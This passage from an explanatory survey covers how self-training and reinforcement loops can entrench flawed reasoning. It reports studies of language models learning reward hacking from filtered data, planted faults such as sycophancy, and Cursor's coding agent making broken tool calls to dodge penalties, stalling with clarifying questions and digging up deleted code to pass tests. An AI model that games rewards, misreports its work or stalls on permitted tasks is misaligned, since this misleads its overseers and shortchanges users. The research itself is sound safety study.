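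Ding tried a bonus for varied answers within a batch, which discourages answering 1 everywhere. In simulations of the simple model, a large enough bonus stabilized training against that collapse. In the small Transformer, the answers to different problems instead shifted together in another way unrelated to the task, and accuracy still suffered.

Of these methods, only early stopping and the version of the easy subset that uses known answers add information from outside the model. The others can slow the process or block one route to collapse, but they can't distinguish a confident wrong majority from a confident right one. A few well-chosen human answers might help a lot. *The Race Is Decided Early!* describes a way to predict, before training, which questions are still open, and a developer could use something like it to decide which answers are worth paying for.

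### The errors now change the check

Flawed reasoning could spread with stored answers, but the accepted answer to the ticket problem stayed 3 no matter how often the model wrote 6. If the accepted answer is instead chosen by a vote among the model's own answers, it becomes 6 once the model writes 6 most often.

Youden's index, the checker's acceptance rate for right answers minus its rate for wrong ones, measures this effect. For a three-attempt vote between two answers, the index is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. This is the same factor that separates Ding's formula from the answer-key version. If the model is right 40 percent of the time, the index is −0.2, so wrong answers become more common. Once training has lowered accuracy to 20 percent, the index is −0.6. The check therefore gets worse at catching errors as the loop reinforces them.

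## Reward hacking learned from data with the hacks removed

Majority voting fails when the model's own errors determine which outputs pass, but even a check that catches every bad output can leave data that is unsafe to train on. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) showed this on coding problems. It removed every solution that cheated on the tests and trained a model on the honest ones, and the model then cheated more often than before.

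### The experiment

Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, so a program can pass it only with a special case, such as a line that returns 20 for those three numbers. The researchers counted solutions with these special cases as reward hacks.

They built the training data in three steps:

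1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote ten solutions to each problem. Its instructions encouraged it to pass the tests even if that took a special case. Under these instructions, 28 percent of its solutions were hacks, according to a second language model that acted as judge.
2. The researchers kept one honest solution per problem, chosen at random, and dropped any problem that had none. This left 146 solutions, each with its rationale.
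3. They deleted the instructions that encouraged hacking and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on what remained. (STaR's rationalization also removes a hint before training.)

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on its honest solutions with the instructions left in. That copy hacked less often than the original, as one would expect. The increase therefore depended on changing the prompt.

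Training on honest solutions with the instructions to hack deleted produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with those instructions left in. One reader of the post objected that this comparison is misleading, and the objection seems right, because a model trained on hacks together with an instruction to hack may learn to hack only when told to. Training only on hacks with the instructions deleted produced the most hacking.

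### How honest solutions could teach hacking

Azarbal and her co-authors propose that the kept solutions contained no hacks but their rationales focused unusually heavily on the tests, and training reinforced that focus. Half of the rationales mention a test case, 32 percent state an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent point out that a test is wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model wrote that the test was wrong and discussed adding a condition to get around it. The program it then wrote was a correct one-liner, so the filter kept the solution.

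Most of the rationales are less suspicious than that one. Azarbal drew ten at random and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

A filter could remove every hack and still leave data that encourages hacking, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the rationales that focus on the tests end in a hack, compared with 5 percent of the others. Suppose also that the model focuses on the tests in half of its rationales when instructed to pass them, but in only 10 percent under a neutral prompt.

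| Invented example | Rationales that focus on tests | Solutions that hack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, neutral prompt | 10% | 9.5% |
| Original model, prompt that encourages hacking | 50% | 27.5% |
| Solutions kept for training | 34% | 0% |
| Trained model, if it copies only the focus on tests | 34% | 20.5% |

The filter lowers the share of test-focused rationales from 50 to 34 percent. That is still more than three times the usual share under a neutral prompt, so training under a neutral prompt increases hacking. In the control, the prompt stays the same, so the share falls and hacking decreases.

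The last row assumes that the model learns to think about the tests but doesn't learn to follow that thinking with honest code. A model that copied the data exactly would never hack. One reader suggested that the model has weak habits about what to write in a rationale but a strong habit of making its answer fit the rationale, so training changes the rationales more than the code that a given rationale leads to. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

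Results from other models fit the example fairly well. GPT-4o hacked more after the researchers trained it on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions with the instructions deleted. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. Perhaps their reasoning already focused on the tests so often that even this data reduced that focus. But in every model, deleting the instructions led to more hacking than leaving them in.

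Even when a perfect check removes every output that hacks, the reasoning behind the remaining outputs can still teach a model to hack. The evidence comes from a small study that artificially changed the prompt between sampling and training, on one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why the most capable models hack today. An ordinary expert-iteration loop samples and trains with the same prompt, so it is closer to the study's control, in which hacking decreased.

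### Other explanations

The data may still have contained hacks, since a language model judge did most of the filtering. Azarbal replied that the dataset was small enough to check much of it by hand. The researchers found and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in the multiple-choice version, where the model chooses between an honest program and a special-cased one. That version needs no judge, so missed hacks probably don't explain the result.

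Another reader suspected that filtering had changed the mix of problems. On some problems, hacking is so unnatural that a model inclined to hack can do little more than talk about it. If the filter mostly removes problems where hacking is easy, the remaining data could contain a lot of this talk. The reader gave an 80 percent chance that keeping one honest solution per problem would at least halve the effect in models other than GPT-4o-mini.

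The effect appeared even though the researchers had already kept one honest solution per problem. With ten attempts, a problem on which the model hacks 80 percent of the time still has an 89 percent chance of yielding at least one honest solution. The filter therefore removed few problems other than those on which the model hacked almost every time, which answers most of the objection.

The data may have carried the tendency in a form no reader could see, and this is harder to rule out. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's traits even though the outputs seem unrelated to them. Subliminal learning tends to be strongest when both models started from the same weights. If it explained the whole effect here, GPT-4o-mini's solutions should not have affected other models. They did, so the researchers concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal.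 But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that a tendency to hack can spread without readable reasoning. The researchers trained a model to cheat at games, had it produce number sequences, and trained three copies of the original model on 100,000 correct examples. The copies hacked in 50 to 62.5 percent of 64 test episodes, while the control models showed no increase. However, the copies learned from the cheating model's probabilities for up to 32 tokens at each position, which contain far more information than the text alone. Azarbal and her co-authors trained on the text of only 146 solutions.

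Readers proposed training on the programs without their rationales, or having another model rewrite the rationales first, and Azarbal agreed that both tests would be valuable. In a later comment on a similar experiment by other researchers, Azarbal wrote that stronger filters on the reasoning had reduced the bad behaviour but not eliminated it. Azarbal thinks suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning probably both contribute, but are hard to separate because the rationales may carry the subliminal signal too.

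### Reversing the change of prompt

If sampling under a bad prompt and training under a neutral one encourages hacking, doing the reverse might discourage it. In follow-up work, Azarbal, Gillioz, Turner and others tested this by sampling outputs under a neutral prompt or one that discouraged bad behaviour, then training on those outputs under a prompt more tolerant of it. They call this method recontextualization.

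One experiment used Python problems from MBPP with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. The researchers sampled several solutions to each problem from GPT-4.1-mini, then trained the model on those that passed the most tests. This selection favours hacks, and ordinary training made them more common. The best results came from asking for a general solution during sampling, then training with an instruction to do anything to pass the tests.

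Another experiment ran three rounds of expert iteration with a reward for both good answers and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Recontextualization reduced sycophancy compared with ordinary training and kept answer quality about the same. This is useful evidence for loops with a flawed check, because the researchers changed only the prompts and not the reward.

Some models trained with recontextualization became slightly worse at following instructions, probably because their training data paired instructions to misbehave with outputs that often didn't follow them. In an experiment on deception, recontextualization did better than ordinary training when the lie detector used in the reward caught 70 percent of lies, but worse when it caught 95 percent, with 6.0 percent deceptive answers compared with 4.4 percent for ordinary training. Azarbal accepts that the method can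 sometimes hurt learning.

The researchers also found that random prompts worked about as well in the deception experiment. The mismatch between prompts caused the training algorithm to ignore many outputs, which kept the model closer to its starting point. So part of the benefit in that experiment did not come from the prompts' instructions.

### When a few hacks get past the filter

Filters on real training data are rarely perfect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a few hacks remain in fine-tuning data and the model then goes through RLVR.

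Their task is based on the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file, and it can edit both. It can find a correct expression, or cheat by changing the problem or making the test accept anything. The reward during training depends on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check the arithmetic against the original problem, so they know exactly when a model has cheated.

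The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on this data and then trained them with GRPO.

Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six. These models hacked almost never at the start of reinforcement learning, but several learned to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking on 96.3 percent of problems when it gave its most probable output. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, and some smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

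In the odds formula, a successful change to the test is a shortcut that always passes. If honest attempts passed 60 percent of the time, training the model to imitate its passing attempts exactly would raise the share of hacks from 1.2 percent to more than half in nine rounds. GRPO updates the model differently, but it also favours hacks because they pass more often than honest attempts.

Khalifa and colleagues also removed all the hacks from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model correctly solved about 78 percent of problems, the best result among the remedies they tried. This is strong evidence that those few hacks caused this model's later collapse.

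Removing the hacks was enough here but not for Azarbal and her co-authors. This is probably because o4-mini wasn't instructed to cheat, so its honest solutions probably contained little reasoning about how to get around the test. It may also have helped that the data included only summaries of o4-mini's reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

A separate experiment varied the share of hacks in a fixed total of 2,000 fine-tuning examples. Higher shares led to earlier hacking in all three small models. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent whether the data contained 5, 10 or 20 percent hacks. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent with the smallest share and at roughly 45 to 52 percent with the larger ones.

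The hacking spread from Countdown to HumanEval, where it took a different form. Khalifa and colleagues showed models some of the HumanEval tests and looked for programs that simply returned the expected values. Among the programs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share of these hacks rose from 3 percent in the original model to 38 percent after both stages of training. A language model judged which programs were hacks, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human ones.

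There is no reason to treat 1 percent as a general danger level. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) compared 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems and recorded when hacks came to make up at least half of a model's attempts. Models that hacked more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach that point. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected the timing, and repeated runs with the same settings gave different results.

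Demonstrations that contain hacks can even help prevent hacking if most of them are honest. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses Countdown-Code with demonstrations, 10 percent of which are hacks. Ordinary RLVR, which rewarded only passing the test, quickly led to hacking. The paper's alternative, VARL, adds a second reward, learned from the demonstrations, that discourages outputs unlike them. It produced very little hacking and solved nearly as many problems as training on the true reward.

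## Self-training on models with planted faults

Khalifa and colleagues' models learned hacking from another model's solutions. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute deliberately planted a fault in models, then trained them on their own outputs to see whether the fault grew. Models with planted faults are called "model organisms", after the species that biologists study to learn about humans.

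The paper studies consistency training, a family of methods that push a model to agree with itself across repeated samples or different versions of a prompt. Most of the methods it tests closely resemble rejection-sampling fine-tuning without stored answers.

### Three phases, four faults, seven methods

Each run had three phases:

1. The researchers fine-tuned an open model on examples that taught it a fault, then measured how often the fault appeared.
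2. The faulty model answered new prompts, and one of the methods below turned its answers into training examples.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the faulty model on those examples and measured the fault again.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B hacked about 76 percent of the time after the first phase. It then wrote three answers to each of 500 new prompts and trained on the one it was most confident in for each prompt. The loop ran only once, so these experiments can't show whether a fault keeps growing over repeated rounds.

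| Fault | Training examples | Test | Average rate after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | about 1,000 examples of gaming a task | 24 tasks that a model can game | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 examples of subtly risky financial advice | 56 open-ended questions | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation | 2,019 restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with a positive rating | 4,279 reviews that break the pattern | 40.3% |
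| Sycophancy | about 20 mathematics problems | users who propose wrong answers | 77.6% |

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training. For example, a model trained to give risky financial advice may also give harmful answers to someone who is fed up with their husband.

Five of the methods produce new training examples:

- **Self-confidence** keeps whichever of three answers has the highest average log-probability per token.
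- **Diverse decoding** generates three answers in different ways and keeps the one that a separate ranking model scores highest.
- **Multi-view consistency** has the model answer in three formats and keeps the plain answer if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- **Self-refinement** has the model draft an answer and then improve it.
- **Self-rewarding** has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5 and train on the answer with the score attached.

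The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one neutral and one with a cue that encourages the fault. **Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT)** trains the model to answer the prompt with the cue as it would answer the neutral one. **Activation consistency training (ACT)** trains the model to have similar internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for both prompts.

The researchers planted each fault five times in each of five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and once in each of two 70-billion-parameter models. That makes 108 model organisms before excluding the runs in which the planting failed.

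### Learning to agree from correct answers

The method for making a model sycophantic comes from *Selective generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025). As in the study Azarbal led in which honest solutions taught a model to hack, the training data contains no bad behavior. It consists of problems about the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. In some, the user asks for the answer. In the rest, the user proposes an answer that is always correct and asks for confirmation, so the model always confirms it.

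After training, a small Gemma model from Google got better at these problems and at calculating remainders, which does not appear explicitly in the training data. But it also confirmed wrong answers more often, on greatest common divisors, other mathematics and, to a lesser extent, capital cities and medical advice. Azarbal and colleagues counted an agreement as sycophantic only if the model gave the right answer when asked directly, so ignorance doesn't explain the increase. Their confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

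The greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6. If a user proposes 6, a model can respond correctly by working out the answer and comparing, or by just agreeing. If the user proposes 8, only the first approach works, but the training data has no cases where the user is wrong. An answer check would correctly keep every example in this data, but it couldn't distinguish a model that works out the answer from one that just agrees.

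A few wrong users might not be enough to fix this. Suppose a model that checks whether the user is right responds correctly 90 percent of the time, because it sometimes miscalculates. If 5 percent of users are wrong, a model that always agrees responds correctly 95 percent of the time. By the odds formula, agreeing would then become more common in every round, even with a perfect answer key. Checking would become more common only if more than 10 percent of users were wrong.

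The corrections also have to cover the subject on which the model is sycophantic. Azarbal and colleagues added examples in which the model rejects wrong claims about capital cities, but only corrections about greatest common divisors reduced sycophancy on that subject.

Africa and Mani trained on about 20 of these problems, making ten passes over them for the smaller models. They counted every agreement with a wrong answer, even if the model couldn't have solved the problem by itself, so some of the 77.6 percent may reflect poor arithmetic.

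### Which faults grew

Across all methods and model sizes, self-training reduced emergent misalignment in 72 percent of runs and reward hacking in 63 percent, but it reduced sycophancy in only 25 percent. Spurious correlations fell in 50 percent of runs, the rate expected if training had no effect.

The first three shares differ from an even split with p-values below 0.001. But the test treats every run as independent, even though up to seven runs started from the same planted model, so the evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest.

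The totals also mix very different methods. The table separates the methods for models of up to 20 billion parameters, with the average change in percentage points in brackets.

| Runs in which the fault shrank | Five methods that produce new examples | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% (−9.1) | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 61% (−1.8) | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
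| Spurious correlation | 46% (−0.3) | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 24% (+4.2) | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

The first column is the most relevant to expert iteration, and its result for reward hacking is weak. With 125 runs, 58 percent is not significantly different from 50 percent. Most of the average drop comes from diverse decoding, which cut hacking by 27.7 points with a standard deviation of 28.6. The other four methods cut it by 1.5 to 11.6 points.

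ACT and BCT appear far more effective, possibly because they severely damaged the models. After training, these models averaged 28 and 26 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25 percent. The same table lists about 52 percent for the other methods, although a second table lists much lower scores for those methods too. A badly damaged model might hack less simply because it can do very little.

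The figures for emergent misalignment are also hard to reconcile. Africa and Mani rescored 75 of the runs to test their threshold for a misaligned answer. At the usual threshold, the fault had shrunk in 97 percent of those runs, far more than the 61 percent above. The rescoring suggests that training mostly removed borderline answers, because the average drop was 6.7 points when these counted as misaligned but 1.6 points when only the worst answers did.

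Nearly all of the average increase in sycophancy comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which rose by 19.8 points averaged over the five methods. That would leave an average change of less than half a point for the other four models. In each of those four, at least one method reduced sycophancy by 5 to 11 points.

Sycophancy fell in a small share of runs, and this result is more consistent across models. But it may exaggerate how often sycophancy grew, because the other runs include those with no change, and a model that already agrees with every wrong answer can't become more sycophantic.

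The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta further trained to be a helpful assistant, changed by only −0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that this training strongly protects against increasing sycophancy. That may be true for Llama, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B also appear to be base models.

The effect of ACT and BCT also depends on how a model answers neutral prompts before training. Earlier work had used these methods to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models, which usually answered neutral prompts honestly, so training them to be consistent spread the honest behaviour. The models with planted faults often gave sycophantic answers even to neutral prompts, and consistency training spread those answers instead.

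Africa and Mani think reward hacking shrinks because it is brittle, with each task needing a different trick, while sycophancy grows because agreeing works on all of them. As evidence, they found that the training examples written by an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Their argument is reasonable, but comparing two models gives only indirect evidence of how stable a behaviour is within one model.

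The 70-billion-parameter models also complicate the account, because reward hacking grew in all ten of its runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment shrank in all ten of its runs. The researchers suggest that larger models hack more coherently. The ten runs for each fault come from only two planted models, so the pattern could also be peculiar to those two.

### When picking the best output spreads a fault

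Africa and Mani also prove a result about selection, their Proposition 3.2. Suppose a developer draws $k$ independent outputs to a prompt, scores each one, and keeps the output with the highest score, $Y^*$. Let $M(Y) = 1$ mean that output $Y$ shows the fault, and let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an output with score $s$ shows it. If $\eta(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises, then

$$P\big(M(Y^*) = 1\big) \;\ge\; P\big(M(Y) = 1\big)$$

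and the left side never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta(s)$ never rises with $s$, the inequality reverses and selection reduces the fault.

If $F(t)$ is the probability that one output scores at most $t$, the probability that all $k$ outputs do is $F(t)^k$, which is no larger than $F(t)$. The best of $k$ outputs therefore tends to score higher than a single one. If higher-scoring outputs show more of the fault, the selected outputs will show more of it.

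For example, suppose half of a model's outputs get a high score, and the fault appears in 50 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest. A single output has the fault 40 percent of the time. The best of three outputs has a high score 87.5 percent of the time, so it has the fault 47.5 percent of the time. Drawing more outputs brings this closer to 50 percent but never above it. If the two fault rates were swapped, the best of three would have the fault only 32.5 percent of the time.

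The proposition extends the odds formula's condition for growth to any score, including a reward model's. An answer check is the special case with only two scores, where the two conditions are the same. The proposition describes only which outputs enter the training set, not how the model changes when it trains on them.

### Training without selection

Selection explained little of what happened. According to the proposition, selection has almost no effect when $\eta$ is flat. In most of the cases Africa and Mani examined, $\eta$ was close to flat, varying by less than 10 points across scores. For instance, when diverse decoding picked outputs from the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, the hacking rate stayed between 47 and 56 percent whatever the score.

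To test this more directly, the researchers trained four of the smaller models on their single most probable answer to each prompt, with no selection. In a separate experiment, they had each of these models write several answers and kept the one that an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored highest. The second experiment is the closest to ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Each figure below covers 20 runs.

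| Runs in which the fault shrank | No selection | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 70% (−7.1) | 65% (−6.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 80% (−0.8) | 75% (−0.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 40% (+1.2) | 40% (+1.7) |
| Sycophancy | 30% (−0.7) | 10% (+1.5) |

The two columns are very similar except for sycophancy. Training on the answers a reward model rated best reduced hacking no more than training on whatever the model was most likely to write. Diverse decoding was an exception, reducing hacking by 28.9 points more than training without selection on matched runs (p < 0.001).

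With the reward model, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs (p = 0.0004), so the increase is statistically clear, but it averages just 1.5 points. The proposition would explain the increase if the reward model gives higher scores to agreeable answers.

Weak evidence suggests that the other selection methods also increase sycophancy. Compared with training without selection, multi-view consistency raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more (p = 0.042), and self-confidence raised it by 6.7 points more (p = 0.062). Neither difference would be significant after correcting for the number of methods compared. Sampling may also have contributed, because several methods sampled their answers at random, while the version without selection always took the most probable answer.

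Surprisingly, even training without selection reduced hacking. These models hacked in most of the tests, so one would expect their most probable answers to contain many hacks, and training on those answers to reinforce hacking. Africa and Mani attribute the drop to a shift in distribution, meaning that the new training examples differ overall from what the model would normally write, but they acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal explanation.

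The source of the examples did matter. Replacing half of Llama-3.1-8B's own examples with ones from an original 8-billion-parameter Llama model increased the drop in hacking from 19.5 to 39.0 percent, which makes sense if the original model's answers don't contain the fault. But replacing half with examples from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model reduced the drop from 24.9 to 2.4 percent.

The two starting figures, 19.5 and 24.9, describe the same condition with nothing replaced, so the gap between them suggests a good deal of noise. The stated hacking rate before self-training was 22.78 percent, so the drop of 39.0 can't be in percentage points.

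### Planted faults may be easy to remove

A simpler explanation for the shrinking faults is that almost any further fine-tuning weakens them. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (2026), warn that fine-tuning a model to reveal a planted deception can accidentally erase the deception, which makes the method look successful. One reader of their post suggested that training the model on its own responses might erase less of the deception, because the model's weights would have to change less. If so, self-training could still weaken planted faults, but it should do so less than other fine-tuning.

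How a model learned a fault also affects how long the fault lasts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) takes two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned a behaviour in different ways and trains both on harmless, unrelated data. The behaviour lasted longer in the version that had an extra stage of training on a written description of how the model should behave. Africa and Mani used brief fine-tuning on small datasets, so a fault learned over a long training process might be harder to remove than theirs.

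Planting a fault can do other damage. *Your model organisms might be fried* reports that existing model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they were made from. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe two models that showed a planted quirk equally often, about 71 percent of the time. One chatted normally while the other repeated itself, a difference that the fault rate alone wouldn't reveal.

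This could explain a side effect in the experiments by Africa and Mani. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how far models comply with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 after planting to 0.113 after self-training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Self-training may have made the models less safe, but part of the rise could also come from the models recovering ordinary ability, since a model too damaged to give a useful answer would probably score near zero.

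If fine-tuning tends to weaken planted faults, the drops in reward hacking are poor evidence that self-training would remove hacking that arose naturally. The rise in sycophancy is harder to dismiss because it happened despite that tendency, but it may not carry over to natural sycophancy. The models with planted sycophancy agreed with most wrong answers from the start, so they trained on many sycophantic outputs. A model that only occasionally agrees with wrong answers would train mostly on honest corrections.

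None of the seven methods used an answer key. Checking responses against a key would remove those that agree with a wrong user, so agreement would become rarer if enough users were wrong. If users were nearly always right, as in the data that planted the sycophancy, almost every response that agreed with them would pass the check.

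## How training on deployment records differs from these experiments

Developers rarely have an answer key for the work a deployed model does, but they can train on which of its outputs users keep and which they discard. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, has published fairly detailed accounts of doing this.

### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so there is plenty of training data.

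In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

So showing a suggestion increases the expected reward only if the user has more than a 25 percent chance of accepting it. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to other places in the code to suggest more edits.

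The method needs fresh data from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model may therefore have learned mainly to hold back suggestions that users would have rejected. Jain doesn't report any unwanted behaviour.

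### Cursor's coding agent

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. A cycle takes about five hours.

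The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Edits by the improved version stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less often, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and the post gives no confidence intervals.

The training also produced two unwanted behaviours:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
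- **Too many questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply, but Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

The first behaviour depends on negative rewards. If success earned 1, failure −1 and a discarded example 0, a broken call that got the example discarded would earn a higher average reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success was below half. A loop that trains only on successes also drops failed attempts, so a broken call has no advantage there. No one could therefore have predicted this problem from experiments with STaR or rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

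### A pipeline that tries to exclude lucky guesses

Other developers use something much closer to the laboratory loop inside a larger training process. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a Tencent model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. The developers first trained a version of it by reinforcement learning. They didn't reuse the attempts from that training, because those mixed correct and spurious reasoning. Instead, the trained model wrote four new attempts at each question, and the developers filtered them in three ways:

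1. The answer had to score above a threshold on the reward used in the earlier training.
2. A language model judged whether the reasoning was coherent, free of repetition and based on what the image showed.
3. The developers favoured questions on which the attempts agreed, to reduce the risk of keeping lucky guesses.

This left about a million examples. The developers mixed them with examples that gave answers without reasoning, then fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the mixture. They ran this loop once and considered that sufficient.

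The agreement filter works well against random guesses but not against a reliable shortcut. The table uses the pass rates from the earlier hypothetical cases to show how often all four attempts would be right if each used the same kind of reasoning.

| Kind of reasoning | One attempt is right | All four are right |
|---|---|---|
| Guess among five options | 20% | 0.2% |
| Guess on a yes/no question | 50% | 6% |
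| Sound reasoning with occasional slips | 90% | 66% |
| Shortcut | 98% | 92% |

Requiring agreement would increase the shortcut's advantage over sound reasoning. The second filter might catch the shortcut, as filters that checked the steps in grade-school mathematics sometimes did, but only if the flaw is visible in the text.

The finished model averaged 65.6 percent on 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 percent for a smaller model from the previous generation. The difference doesn't show how well the filters worked, because the developers also changed the data and the architecture.

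### Acceptance is not correctness

All these questions had reference answers. User acceptance is a different check, because users can accept wrong results, as well as right results reached through flawed reasoning. They can also reject sound work because they dislike its style or have changed their minds.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a data import that stops with an error message. The agent can correct the badly formatted date that causes the error, or add code that ignores all errors. Either change makes the message disappear, but the second silently loses data.

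Suppose an attempt at a real fix works 80 percent of the time and users accept it when it does, while a bad fix that ignores the error always makes the message disappear. In the odds formula, $a$ is 0.8, and $g$ is the share of users who accept the bad fix. If 40 percent of users notice and reject it, $g$ is 0.6 and the bad fix becomes rarer. If only 10 percent reject it, $g$ is 0.9 and it spreads. Starting from 5 percent of attempts, it would reach about 15 percent after 10 rounds and 64 percent after 30.

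So training on acceptance can improve reasoning if enough users check the work. Cursor's record of whether edits stay in the codebase is a better signal than an immediate click, because people have had time to find mistakes. But Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If someone noticed the data missing from the import a week later, the next update would already have rewarded the bad fix.

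They expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge whether a finished result succeeded instead of judging a single edit. Each judgment would also cover more unexamined steps.

### Flawed work may pass more often than in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study that counted errors in solutions to grade-school problems, warns against applying its results too widely. The researchers expect rewards for right answers to encourage sound reasoning more in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually makes the right number harder to reach. In other fields, bad behaviour can help a model get a good rating. They give manipulation as an example, since it may raise the satisfaction that users report.

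This is probably the most important difference for the first question, whether the loop reinforces flawed reasoning. Users might rate a confident explanation of a wrong answer as highly as a cautious explanation of a right one, or higher. Sycophancy also grew in most of the self-training runs with planted faults, even without a user to reward it.

Success in programming is probably harder to check than in arithmetic but easier than in general conversation, because developers can run and test code. But a model can pass every test without working out the solution itself. Cursor created training tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it so that the tests passed. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a deleted function's signature in a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming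 interface.

### Users choose the tasks

The experiments reuse the same few thousand problems across rounds, while users bring new tasks every day. Training on these new tasks makes memorized answers less of a concern and gives the model practice on the work people want done, so it should lead to fewer errors than training on a small, fixed set.

However, real requests are often vague. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, compares public benchmarks with tasks from the company's own engineers. The engineers' descriptions were shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks, but the solutions were larger, with a median of 181 changed lines of code compared with 7 to 10. A vague request can have several good solutions, so a single stored answer isn't enough to check the result. Larger changes also take longer to review,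 so flawed ones pass more easily.

People also choose tasks based on how much they trust the model. If they mostly bring work they expect it to do well, the records will contain many easy successes and relatively few flawed ones. As the model improves, they may give it harder work. The latest version of Cursor's task set involves more than twice as many files and lines of code as the first, partly because the company updates it to match what developers delegate. Right answers to harder problems come from flawed reasoning more often, as they did with Minerva, so the share of false positives in the records could rise even if the model's reasoning on each task stayed the same.

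Users may also stop asking for things the model does badly. Its failures would then disappear from the records, along with the occasional good attempts that could have taught it to do better.

### Nobody reads most of the records

In the grade-school experiments, people marked 200 solutions from each trained model, which is too few to detect small changes between successive versions of a product. Suppose 10 percent of the accepted work from one version is flawed and 12 percent from the next. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, reviewers would have to examine about 3,800 accepted pieces from each version. People could not practically do this with a new version every five hours, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

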